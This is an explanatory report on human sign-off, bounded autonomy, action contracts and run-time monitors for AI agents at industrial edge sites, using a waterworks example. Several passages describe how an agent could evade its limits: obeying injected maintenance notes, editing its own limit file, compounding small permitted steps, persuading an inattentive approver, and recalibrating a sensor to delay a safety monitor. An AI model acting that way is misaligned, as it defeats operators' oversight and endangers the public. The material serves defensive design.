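# Human sign-off for consequential decisions by AI agents that run at the edge

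## What an edge-deployed AI agent is and where a person can stand in its decisions

An edge-deployed AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions, carries them out through tools or machinery, and runs on or near the equipment that supplies its data. For example, an agent running on a computer in the control cabinet of a town's water pumping station might read the pressure sensors and open valves. Suppose the pressure readings on the outgoing main climb one night. Opening a relief valve would lower the pressure before a pipe bursts. But if a sensor has failed and the pressure is normal, opening it would dump treated water and leave several streets without supply. The operator on duty is in a control room forty kilometres away, and the utility must decide whether the agent may open the valve before the operator agrees.

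A sign-off is a named person's explicit approval of a specific action before the system carries it out. Whether the utility should require one for the valve depends partly on what kind of system it has installed. People use the word "agent" loosely.

### Running the model on site

The edge is the outer end of a computer network, where it meets the physical world, far from the data centres that make up the cloud. An edge model may run on a device such as a camera or a pump controller, on a gateway (a small computer that gathers data from many devices and passes it on), or on a server in the building. *Agentic Performance at the Edge* (2026) describes hardware that ranges from such gateways to private miniature data centres and industrial controllers with no graphics processor. Language models, the text-trained models behind chatbots, used to be too big for most of this equipment. *Trust Mechanisms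 for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) attributes the change to small models designed for on-device use, compression that shrank them further, and more efficient software that runs them on ordinary processors. The study's tests ran on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer on a single small circuit board.

A plant that runs the model locally avoids the delay of a round trip to the data centre. Krans and Idzikowski (2026), in *Agentic AI in OT*, contrast camera-based quality inspection, which is time-sensitive, with the analysis of historical data, which can wait. (OT is operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes.) Running locally also saves bandwidth. A few pressure readings cost almost nothing to send, but *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points to costs that rise with long inputs and video, and rise further when many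 people use the service at once.

The third gain is privacy. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that the manufacturer GE Vernova installed at two gas-fired plants to help engineers trace the causes of shutdowns. Site policy forbids data from leaving the plant, which ruled out a cloud model. Finally, a local model keeps working when the connection drops, but the outage may also cut it off from the person who would approve its actions.

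Some practitioners who turned to local models for confidentiality found them weaker than the large cloud models, according to *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. Local models can also be slow. In a benchmark, Fu and Gabriel's local assistant took a median of 4.8 seconds to answer a question, while a gas turbine's controller typically runs its logic every few tens of milliseconds. At 30 milliseconds a cycle, the controller completes 160 cycles before the answer arrives.

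### A controller, a predictive model and an agent

The pumping station had automation long before anyone installed an agent. A programmable logic controller, a rugged computer wired to the pumps and valves, follows fixed rules, such as opening a valve when the pressure passes a set limit. An engineer can read the rule and know what the controller will do. The label "AI" does not distinguish these controllers from newer systems, because *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, counts such rule-based routines as AI too.

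A predictive model learns relationships from data. At the station, it might use vibration readings to estimate the chance that a pump bearing will fail within a month. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution because a model's output becomes an action only when software calls a tool that has the authority to change something.

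Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe an agent as running in a loop in which it plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The pumping-station agent might check the rising pressure against the flow meter, open the valve halfway, and read the sensors again before opening it further. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that rule-based automation and self-driving cars also run in loops. Language-model agents are more general because they can act in situations that nobody has described in advance.

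Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, tested how useful that generality is in a simulated factory with six modules around a conveyor belt. One of their nine challenges involved a silent fault, in which equipment reports success but nothing moves. A fixed schedule can handle such a fault only if a programmer foresaw it. One of the three agent designs, in which a central agent directed the others, rerouted the work around the blocked stretch of belt in all ten runs, even though it had no explicit logic for handling failures.

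The same freedom makes an agent harder to predict. Fu and Gabriel first built their assistant as an agent that chose its own database searches. When they ran 40 test questions three times each, the agent made anywhere from 0 to 31 database calls, retrieved different evidence from one run to the next, and took more than 108 seconds for one answer in twenty. They then replaced it with fixed search plans, keeping the language model to explain results and to interpret questions that simple rules could not. The fixed plans retrieved identical evidence every time and scored 94% on correctness against the agent's 85%, though another language model marked the answers. Fu and Gabriel advise using fixed software wherever engineers can list the valid operations beforehand, and agents only where they cannot. Engineers can list the valid operations for much of what a pumping station does.

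### The levels of an industrial plant

Engineers commonly sort industrial equipment with the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from the machinery up to the company's offices. CISA and its partners give examples of established and potential AI uses at each level. These examples apply to the waterworks roughly as follows.

| Level | Equipment | At the waterworks | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
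| 0 | Field devices | Pressure sensors, pumps, valves | Data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The logic controller that moves the valve | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Local supervision | The operator's screen for the station | Models that warn of early equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | The archive of readings from all stations | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
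| 4–5 | Business networks | Work orders, purchasing, planning | Language models and agents that improve workflows, analysis of plant data |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from the plant. The pumping-station agent is an exception because it works at about level 2, where it reads what the controllers report and sends commands back to them. The gas-plant assistant also works lower in the hierarchy than is typical, since it reads from the plant's alarm server and sensor-data archive, but it cannot send anything back.

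How quickly a decision must be made limits where such systems are useful. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for agents in energy systems, keeps them out of the protection loops that react within milliseconds to seconds, where engineers need fixed, testable behaviour. It considers them useful for decisions that take minutes to days, where a person is already weighing information from several parts of the system.

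### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. For example, an agent asks to open a relief valve, and the valve stays shut until the operator agrees. With a human on the loop, the agent opens the valve without approval while the operator watches and can close it again. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or monitors the action, though someone may read the log afterward.

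The first two arrangements differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose a pressure reading leads the agent to try to open a valve while the operator is away from the desk. The valve stays shut if the agent needs approval, but opens if the operator only supervises. Either result can be the bad one, depending on whether the reading was correct.

The phrase "human in the loop" has looser uses. Machine-learning engineers apply it to people who help train a model, for instance by labelling data. CISA and its partners use it for involving operators in decisions more generally. For a system that only advises, they suggest passing its recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. For one that rewrites control logic, they suggest safety thresholds or independent sensor readings that bring a person in. With such a threshold, the agent works alone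 until it reaches the limit, then waits. A utility can also mix arrangements within one station, requiring approval for the relief valve, supervision for pump speeds and neither for routine logging. Bounded autonomy, in which people set the limits beforehand and the agent acts freely inside them, builds on this division.

### Where the model runs and who has authority

Where a model runs and who has authority over its actions are separate choices. An agent in the station's own cabinet may be supervised, and one in a data centre may be acting alone.

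The separation comes from how an agent is built. The model only produces an output, such as an instruction to open valve 3 to 40%. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that output into a command, and Reid and colleagues place approval checkpoints in the harness. It can hold the instruction until the operator agrees, whether the model runs in the same cabinet or on another continent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) represents the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which the agent acts and U the user or institution that delegates authority. Moving M from the cloud to the cabinet does not by itself change what U has delegated. A designer can also give the agent no means of acting. The gas-plant assistant, for example, has a read-only connection, so nothing its model writes can reach the turbine as a command.

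*Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (2026) divides authority into selecting an action, authorizing it, executing it and recovering afterwards. It notes that a model can write a complete plan while authorization, execution and recovery are handled elsewhere. At the pumping station, the agent could choose the valve and how far to open it, the operator could authorize the move, and the old logic controller could carry it out.

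Existing systems show that where a model runs and how much authority it has are separate choices. The gas-plant model runs locally and has no power to act. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, cites greenhouse trials in which versions of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI serves from data centres, directly controlled the climate around live plants. Sight Machine (2026), a manufacturing-software company, sells a product that runs under the security and data governance of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its agents begin by recommending settings, and a manufacturer can later allow them to control particular settings directly without changing where they run.

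An agent's location matters when the connection fails, because a local agent can still act at the station and a cloud agent cannot. The utility must therefore decide beforehand what the local agent may do unattended.

### What industrial agents do in 2026

AI agents deployed at the edge mostly make recommendations. Krans and Idzikowski, who work for ACS, a company that builds industrial equipment and control systems, put most industrial deployments in the earliest phase, in which agents monitor equipment, flag anomalies and leave the decision to an operator. In their typical case, an agent finds that failures correlate with the number of operating cycles rather than elapsed time, and suggests a new maintenance schedule for an operator to review. TechTarget, a trade publication, describes agents that coordinate work more than they control it. These agents work out which technician to send,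 which part the job needs and when a person should look at a recommendation. Both accounts rest on the judgement of practitioners and journalists, and neither counts installations.

The interviews by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues suggest the same, though they cover software engineering at only 12 companies. Seven used AI assistants in production, four gave agents bounded tasks under human review or other checks, and one ran several agents together and still needed people to judge the output. Automated tests catch some software errors before release, but a water main has no equivalent, so it would be odd for utilities to be less cautious.

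In October 2025 the Japanese company Yokogawa reported that several of its AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*. The agents use reinforcement learning, which improves a control strategy by trial and reward, rather than a language model. Yokogawa trained them in a plant simulator and then extended their control in three phases, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. The plant's interlocks, the automatic protections that override everything else, stayed in place. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* gives preliminary savings of 10–15% in steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% in power. Those figures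 come from the companies, and Hydrocarbon Engineering reported that a detailed evaluation was still under way.

Suppliers are preparing to offer agents with similar powers more widely. Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* describes a plan for agents that run close to plant operations and "recommend or initiate corrective actions", with staff in control of critical decisions. A buyer will have to work out which decisions are critical.

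A Swedish test gives some reason to go slowly. Researchers at the institute RISE had AI agents monitor a simulated timber-drying kiln, with the power to diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits. The etn.se article *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* reports that none of the models identified the fault when a humidity sensor began to drift, and that no alarm sounded while the simulated timber spoiled.

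## Bounded autonomy and how it differs from full autonomy

A utility that wants to go slowly can still give an agent some freedom if it first sets the limits. An agent with bounded autonomy can act without sign-off within limits that people set and it cannot change. A fully autonomous agent can choose and carry out any action within its reach, with no actions reserved for people and no duty to ask.

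Suppose the chief engineer at the waterworks approves a rule in March that lets the agent open relief valve 3 by up to 40% whenever two pressure sensors both read above 6 bar. One night in June, both sensors pass 6 bar and the agent opens the valve to 30%. Nobody signs off on that opening, because the rule gave advance approval to the whole class of openings. An opening of 60%, or one based on a single sensor, falls outside the class, so the agent must hand the decision to a person or leave the valve alone.

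Bounded autonomy differs from keeping a human in the loop for every decision. An engineer sets the agent's limits in advance, without seeing the particular case, so the limits are only as good as the engineer's foresight.

Researchers also use "full autonomy" in a more demanding sense. *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen's chapter on military systems, starts from a framework that Kaber published in 2018. In that framework, an autonomous agent can keep functioning in its environment, works without help, and governs itself, which includes defining its own goals. A ship's close-in gun, which detects and shoots down incoming missiles once a sailor has activated it, does not meet the third criterion. According to Kaber, no machine yet meets all three outside known, static environments. Schraagen therefore proposes the term "bounded autonomy", by analogy with Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the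 idea that people reason sensibly about a simplified model of the world. Schraagen argues that machines likewise act independently only within a simplified model of their world, inside boundaries that people set.

For the waterworks, what an agent is permitted to do matters more than whether it meets Kaber's standard. A crude agent with access to every valve and no duty to ask first has full autonomy, even if it would be bad at setting goals. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, likewise treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each step.

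### Three ways to grade one action

The best-known scale, from research on underwater robots, is the ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the levels were a reply to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and were not intended in the original report as guidance for designers. The table below applies the usual condensed version to the relief valve.

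| Level | What happens when the pressure climbs |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator decides and opens the valve with no help |
| 2 | The agent lists all the options, such as opening the valve, slowing the pumps or waiting |
| 3 | The agent narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | The agent recommends opening the valve |
| 5 | The agent opens the valve if the operator approves |
| 6 | The agent opens the valve unless the operator vetoes it within a set time |
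| 7 | The agent opens the valve, then tells the operator |
| 8 | The agent opens the valve and tells the operator only if asked |
| 9 | The agent opens the valve and decides for itself whether to tell the operator |
| 10 | The agent decides and acts, and ignores the operator |

Sign-off is level 5. Level 6 looks like a small step up, but there silence counts as consent.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, whereas a single number for the whole task does not show how much of the work the machine does before anyone decides. At the pumping station, the agent might collect the readings and judge on its own whether a sensor has failed, wait for the operator to choose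 an action, then move the valve automatically. The operator still decides, but using information that the agent has gathered and interpreted.

The Knight Institute's scale is newer, was written for AI agents, and defines its levels by the person's role instead of the machine's. An *operator* runs the night shift herself and asks the agent for a summary of the readings. A *collaborator* shares the work with the agent, which checks the flow meters while she telephones the repair crew, and she can take over its part at any time. A *consultant* answers questions, such as which streets matter most, while the agent plans and acts. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or has reached an action that needs her consent. An *observer* can only read the log and press an emergency off-switch. The essay equates the observer's level with full autonomy and suggests that its risks may outweigh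 its benefits in most cases.

All three schemes grade either a single action or a whole agent, whereas bounded autonomy gives one agent different grades for different actions. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the waterworks agent might be at level 7 for openings up to 40%, level 5 for anything wider and level 1 for chlorine dosing, which it cannot change. Bounded autonomy is closest to the approver's level in the Knight scheme, where users can specify in advance which actions need their approval.

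### What a limit consists of

The permission "open the valve when necessary" sets no limit, because software cannot check it. The chief engineer has to break it down into conditions that a program can test. The following conditions, with invented numbers, might work for valve 3.

| Kind of limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Open or close relief valve 3, and nothing else |
| Range | 0 to 40% open |
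| Rate | At most 10 percentage points every five minutes |
| Total | At most 200 cubic metres of water released in 24 hours |
| Place and time | This station only, from 22:00 to 06:00 |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or sooner if the utility changes the model or the pipework |

The limit in each row prevents something that the others would allow. A valve that stays within its range can still send a damaging pressure wave down the main if it moves too fast, and a valve that moves slowly can still drain a reservoir by morning. The expiry date matters because the engineer approved a particular agent at a particular station. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes the same point about its proposed "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then renew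 it.

The designer must also decide how the controller handles a command outside the permitted range. The controller can refuse the command and return an error, or it can clamp it, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes as forcing a command to the nearest permitted value. For a requested opening *u*, a clamping controller would use max(0, min(40, *u*)), so a request for 100% becomes 40%. Clamping keeps the equipment moving, but an agent that doesn't learn of the change may go on planning as if the valve were fully open.

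### Why a prompt makes a weak limit

The quickest way to limit a language-model agent is to write "never open valve 3 beyond 40%" in its prompt, the text that the model receives before it starts work. The model processes this instruction along with everything else it receives, including sensor readings, maintenance notes and messages from other systems. The instruction makes a 60% command less likely but not impossible. The model may fail to follow it when the input is long, or treat a maintenance note as permission to override it, and an attacker who can write maintenance notes can try to make this happen. Testing provides limited assurance because the same model can respond differently to the same question, as Fu and Gabriel found with their gas-plant agent.

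A separate program that compares 60 with 40 blocks the command every time, whatever text led the model to issue it. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how developers build agents, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) describe tool interactions as brittle when they depend on free-form prompting alone. They attribute gains in reliability to moving such work out of the model, for instance into machine-readable contracts that govern permissions.

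The program must be outside the model, and the agent must not be able to change it. If the agent can edit the file that contains the number 40, it can again ignore the limit. This risk needs particular care at the edge, where the agent and the check may share one small computer. A language model can still help draft the rules. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) describes a system that uses one to turn safety requirements into formal rules. The system runs on redundant hardware inspired by an industrial safety standard, but the paper does not claim full certification.

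Code also has a weakness, because it can enforce only what somebody has managed to express as a test. A program can check that a valve is less than 40% open, but not whether opening it is a sensible response to tonight's readings. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which concerns agents that change cloud-computing infrastructure, separates the two problems. Its gate enforces a fixed procedure, but the judgement about whether a proposed change makes sense remains probabilistic.

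### Typed action contracts

In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) built and tested a system of this kind for office software that manages clients, tasks and invoices. Each action has a typed contract, which describes the action precisely enough for software to check and gives every input a fixed form. Each action passes through the following steps.

1. Developers write a contract for each action. It contains the action's name and purpose, the inputs it accepts, the permission it requires, the validation rules and a link to the code that carries it out.
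2. An operator publishes a list of the actions that the model may know about. New actions stay off the list until someone publishes it again, and the operator can go back to an earlier version.
3. The software works out which listed actions the current user has permission to take and shows the model only those. If a permission check crashes, the action drops off the list.
4. The model chooses an action and fills in the inputs.
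5. The software checks the permission again, looks for missing inputs and applies the same validation rules that apply when staff use the program without AI.
6. If the action belongs to a class that needs approval, it waits until the user confirms or cancels it. Other actions go straight through.
7. The application's own code makes the change. The model has no direct access to the database.

A contract for valve 3 would accept a valve number and an opening between 0 and 40. It could reuse the access rules that already apply to the waterworks' staff.

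Sohail and Haider ran 25 tasks with all the protections on, then repeated them with permission filtering, validation and confirmation switched off. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model, because they reasoned that safe results from a weak model would be stronger evidence for the design.

| | Protections on | Three protections off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
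| Unsafe changes | 0 | 2 |
| Tasks in which a person stepped in | 8 | 0 |
| Average time per routine action | about 6.0 seconds | about 4.5 seconds |

With the protections on, 17 of the 25 tasks needed no human involvement after the initial request. This is an example of bounded autonomy, in which most work proceeds without a person and some stops to wait for one.

The protections also helped the model finish its work. When a user asked for a new client record without giving contact details, the validation step reported which fields were missing, and the model asked for them. Without that step, the model got only a general failure message and guessed until its third attempt succeeded.

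Both unsafe changes involved the wrong client. The user had permission and the inputs were in the correct form, so the application's remaining checks did not block the changes. The full system reduces this risk by searching for matching names and asking the user to choose when it finds several. It asked in three of the four ambiguous cases, compared with one of four with the protections off. The equivalent at the waterworks would be a valid command to a permitted valve at the wrong moment, which a contract alone would not block.

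Sohail and Haider tested their own system on only 25 tasks, ran each task once per condition, and took the speed of manual work from published industry figures instead of timing anyone. They argue that repeating the runs would add nothing for rules enforced by code. That is fair for permission filtering, provided the code is correct, but the argument does not cover protections that depend on the model's output. If the 25 tasks were a random sample, finding zero unsafe changes would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The trial also did not test a version with the limits written only in a prompt, so it supports checks in code but does not measure how much better they are than instructions.

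The pressure in a water main can rise after software checks it and before the valve moves, whereas a client record stays the same during a check. Physical equipment therefore needs continued monitoring after the agent has acted.

### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, a simple, verified monitor sits between a complex controller and the equipment and can take over from the controller. Hobbs and colleagues open with an example in which the complex controller was a human pilot. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system that the US Air Force had begun to install less than two years earlier detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

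In their notation, the main controller produces a desired command *u*<sub>des</sub>. The monitor reads that command and the state of the equipment, *x*, and issues the actual command *u*<sub>act</sub>. It must keep the equipment safe and, within that limit, keep *u*<sub>act</sub> as close as possible to *u*<sub>des</sub>, so most of the time it changes nothing.

Safety here means more than obeying the limits at this moment. Engineers write each limit as a function φ<sub>i</sub>(*x*) that must stay at or above zero, and the states that satisfy all of them form the constraint set. Some of those states are already hopeless. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet. The safe set is the smaller group of states from which the controller can keep the system within the limits from then on:

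*x*(*t*<sub>0</sub>) ∈ *C*<sub>S</sub> ⟹ *x*(*t*) ∈ *C*<sub>S</sub> for all *t* ≥ *t*<sub>0</sub>

Suppose the water main can take 10 bar, the pressure is rising by 0.1 bar a second, and the relief valve needs 30 seconds to have any effect. The pressure will rise another 3 bar after the valve starts to move, so the monitor must act by 7 bar. At 8 bar the main is still intact but no longer safe, because the pressure will reach 11 bar before the valve has any effect.

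The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes as an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, a simpler, trusted baseline controller, and a decision module. The decision module continually checks the equipment and hands control to the baseline if the system could leave its safe region before the next check. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, in which a complex controller flies the aircraft and a second controller, based on the older 747's control laws, keeps it within the limits of the earlier design. At the pumping station, the agent would be the advanced controller and the old logic controller would be the baseline, with a fixed rule to open the valve at 7 bar.

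The decision module can be very fast. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured a decision time for a mobile robot of 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Fu and Gabriel's language model took seconds to answer, so the slow model can plan while the fast module monitors safety.

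The design also suits models that change often. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a more complex main controller doesn't make the monitor harder to verify, and that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when they replace the controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) also removes the need to verify the baseline beforehand, by checking its commands as the system runs. In one of its case studies, groups of F-16s provably avoided collisions even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

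Such proofs hold only if the equipment behaves like the engineers' mathematical model of it. If the pressure sensor fails, a monitor that shares it with the agent will be wrong too. The monitor also protects only against dangers that someone wrote down. A rule that prevents a burst main will not stop the agent from dumping treated water for no reason unless an engineer adds a limit on that.

Language models widen this gap. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) attributes their failures to faulty reasoning and not following procedure, and describes adapting methods like Simplex to them as an open problem. *ADMITBench* (2026) uses the idea for industrial advice. A language model proposes an action, and an independent evaluator decides whether it is eligible and names the first test it failed. But this is a benchmark, with none of the guarantees of a verified system.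 For now, a utility can rely on run-time assurance to keep pressure within bounds, but it has much less protection against the agent's other mistakes.

### Honeywell's position

Russ Ford, president of projects and automation solutions at Honeywell, which makes industrial control systems, told BizTech Magazine's *AI Agents on the Factory Floor* (2026) that "an AI copilot advises; an AI agent acts". He wants agents to carry out approved workflows and verify the results themselves. Operators would supervise the tasks and handle exceptions instead of doing the work, an arrangement Ford calls "human-autonomy teaming".

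He suggests autonomy for tasks that are repetitive, rich in data and covered by clear procedures, such as handling sensor malfunctions, routine startups and shutdowns, responses to weather, shift handovers, logbook updates and process optimization. He would keep humans in the loop for safety-critical decisions, emergencies, regulatory compliance, significant ambiguity, novel situations and "operational envelope changes", meaning changes to the range in which the plant may run. He says agents may use generative AI to analyse a situation, but "any operational action must remain constrained by deterministic rules". He also wants companies to test agents in simulators and digital twins (software replicas of the plant) before giving them authority in production.

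This is bounded autonomy with advance approval. TeckNexus' *Where Industrial AI Agents Should Be Allowed to Act Alone*, a commentary on the interview, interprets it as permission to carry out approved workflows without sign-off at each step. The commentary cautions that this is one vendor's view, not an independent standard.

Two items on Ford's lists, sensor malfunctions and ambiguity, are harder to apply than they look. Ford names sensor malfunctions as an early use, but in the Swedish kiln test none of the models detected that a sensor was drifting. Agents may do well once something else has detected the fault. TeckNexus praises ambiguity as a more precise boundary than "low risk", and says that the design sets the bounds rather than the agent's own judgement about when to ask. But a program can test a pressure limit because it is a number, while somebody or something has to recognize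 that a situation is ambiguous. If the model does this, that part of the boundary depends on the model's judgement again.

### Where the definition comes under strain

An agent can stay within every limit and still reach a setting nobody approved. Suppose it may raise the station's target pressure by 1% an hour, with no cap on the total. After 72 permitted steps, a target of 4 bar has passed 8 bar, since 1.01<sup>72</sup> is about 2.05. The engineer's advance approval covered each step but not the doubling. Sohail and Haider list a similar threat, a series of actions whose combined effect exceeds the user's authority. A daily cap only slows the increase. The utility needs a cap on the total change from the value the engineer originally approved, or a limit on the pressure itself.

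The same thing can happen across several agents. Two stations might each release their permitted 200 cubic metres from a reservoir that can spare only 300. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes this as substantially harder than guarding one controller, because engineers must also reason about how independent controllers interact. The reservoir needs its own limit in addition to the limit for each station.

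Limits can also be so wide that they exclude nothing. One of Schraagen's examples is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target of a general type, such as a radar, and then attacks it. Schraagen counts it as boundedly autonomous because people programmed the target types, and sees only a difference of degree between it and a guided missile aimed at one target. By that reasoning almost any programmed machine has bounded autonomy, and the term is of no use to a buyer. The definition used here allows a stricter test, which is whether someone can name an action that the agent could take but the limits forbid. If a valve can physically move between 0 and 100%, a rule permitting 0 to 100% does not limit it. Even a rule that forbids something may be too loose for meaningful approval if the engineer who signed it could not have foreseen what it would allow.

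An agent can propose changes to its own limits and still have bounded autonomy, as long as a person decides and the agent cannot make the change itself. After a quiet summer, the waterworks agent might suggest raising its ceiling from 40 to 50%. Ford would leave that decision to people because a higher ceiling changes the operating envelope. In Sohail and Haider's system, an operator must publish any new list of actions. Schraagen considers a system that rewrites its own rules without human involvement too unpredictable for military commanders to accept.

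Proposals also carry a risk. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the possibility that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive person to approve risky actions. Five requests for 10 percentage points each would raise the ceiling from 40 to 90%, so the engineer should compare every request with the original limit as well as the current one. The agent may also be able to shift the 7-bar takeover point without changing the rule, by recalibrating the pressure sensor. If the sensor reads 1 bar too low, the takeover is delayed until the true pressure is 8 bar. The utility would therefore also have to prevent the agent from changing the sensor's calibration.

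## Which decisions are consequential and how an agent knows when to ask

The 40% cap on valve 3 reflects one engineer's judgement that wide openings matter more than narrow ones. A utility that gives an agent dozens of possible actions has to judge how much each one matters. A decision is consequential if a mistake in it could seriously harm people, property, rights or essential services, or could not easily be undone. This definition is broad because the narrower ones used by lawyers and by safety engineers each leave out decisions that an edge agent could make.

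### The legal meaning

Colorado's current AI law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, defines a consequential decision as a "decision, determination, or action made about a consumer" that concerns the provision of something in a covered domain or the person's "access to, eligibility for, selection for, or compensation for" it. The seven domains are education, employment, buying or renting a home, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. A decision about price or terms also counts if it is likely to materially limit someone's access. Employees and job applicants are consumers for this purpose.

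The law covers only technology that processes personal data to help decide something about an individual. It excludes routine scheduling and workflow management that have no material influence on access or pay, along with activities relating to technologies for "system reliability". The pumping-station agent is outside the law because it reads pressures and makes decisions about a water main. A town that ran the station might also be exempt. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has said the act does not apply to state and local governments.

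The governor signed the law in May 2026, replacing a 2024 act that was weeks from taking effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Department of Law adopted detailed rules on November 19, 2026, but a federal court order temporarily restricts enforcement while a lawsuit continues, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

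California's privacy regulations define a "significant decision" as "a decision that results in the provision or denial of" services or opportunities in finance, housing, education, work or health care, as quoted by the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026). Colorado's list includes insurance and public benefits, but California's does not. California's regulations took effect on January 1, 2026. Businesses already using automated decision-making have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the requirements for that technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Updates to the CCPA Regulations* (2026).

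California's rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. Mayer Brown explains that a reviewer prevents this replacement only if she can interpret the output, considers it with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's law applies whenever the output is a more than trivial factor that affects the outcome, so it can cover a recommendation that a person then accepts or rejects. A hiring tool whose output gets the review California requires could therefore fall outside that state's rules but still be covered by Colorado's law.

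Some edge agents make decisions about people, such as an agent on a warehouse gateway that assigns packing jobs to named workers. California's definition of a significant decision includes allocating work to employees, so the agent's assignments probably count as significant if no qualified person reviews them. In Colorado they might count as routine scheduling, unless the better-paid jobs keep going to the same workers.

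### The engineering meaning

Safety engineers usually define risk as a combination of how severe a physical harm would be and how likely it is. For machinery, they may also consider how often people are near the hazard and whether those people could get out of the way in time.

Multiplying severity by likelihood gives an expected loss, but engineers often plot the two on a grid instead. Suppose a burst main would cost £400,000 and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in a year, while a pressure dip costs £40 and happens ten times a year. Both have an expected loss of £400 a year, but a grid lets the engineers rank the burst higher because it could also kill someone.

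This method covers the burst main, which neither state's definition does, but it could miss a problem with the warehouse agent. An engineer would check whether the agent sends two forklifts down the same aisle or gives one person too much heavy lifting. An agent that always gives one worker the worst-paid jobs would pass, because nobody gets hurt.

Other decisions could escape both definitions. Suppose a private water company's agent confuses two accounts and closes a valve, cutting off water to a family that has paid its bill. Water supply is not one of California's five areas, and coverage in Colorado would depend on whether the supply counts as an essential government service. An engineer looking for physical hazards might find nothing wrong, because the valve closed correctly.

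### Four tests

Both definitions look at the kind of harm. Sandhya Arun, chief technology officer of the IT services company Wipro, also considers how easily the company can undo an action. In an opinion article for the Financial Express, she combines consequence with reversibility to give four settings:

| | Hard to reverse | Easy to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious consequences** | A person authorizes the action | The agent may act within limits, if the company can cap the exposure, detect errors and roll them back |
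| **Minor consequences** | The agent has narrow permissions and software checks each action first | The agent acts alone within tested limits |

Arun cautions that reversing an action does not necessarily repair the harm it caused. Her framework is a vendor's advice and she reports no trial of it, but a chief engineer can answer its two questions for each action. For an edge agent, the engineer also needs to ask how many people or machines the action could affect, because software can send one mistake to many sites at once. The engineer also needs to ask how the action could affect people's rights, because the warehouse agent could treat a worker unfairly without causing physical harm.

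The table below applies the four tests to five decisions. A setpoint is the value a controller tries to maintain, such as a pressure of 4 bar.

| Decision | Severity | Reversibility | Number affected | Effect on rights | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise one setpoint from 4.0 to 4.1 bar | Low | Minutes | One station | None | Advance approval |
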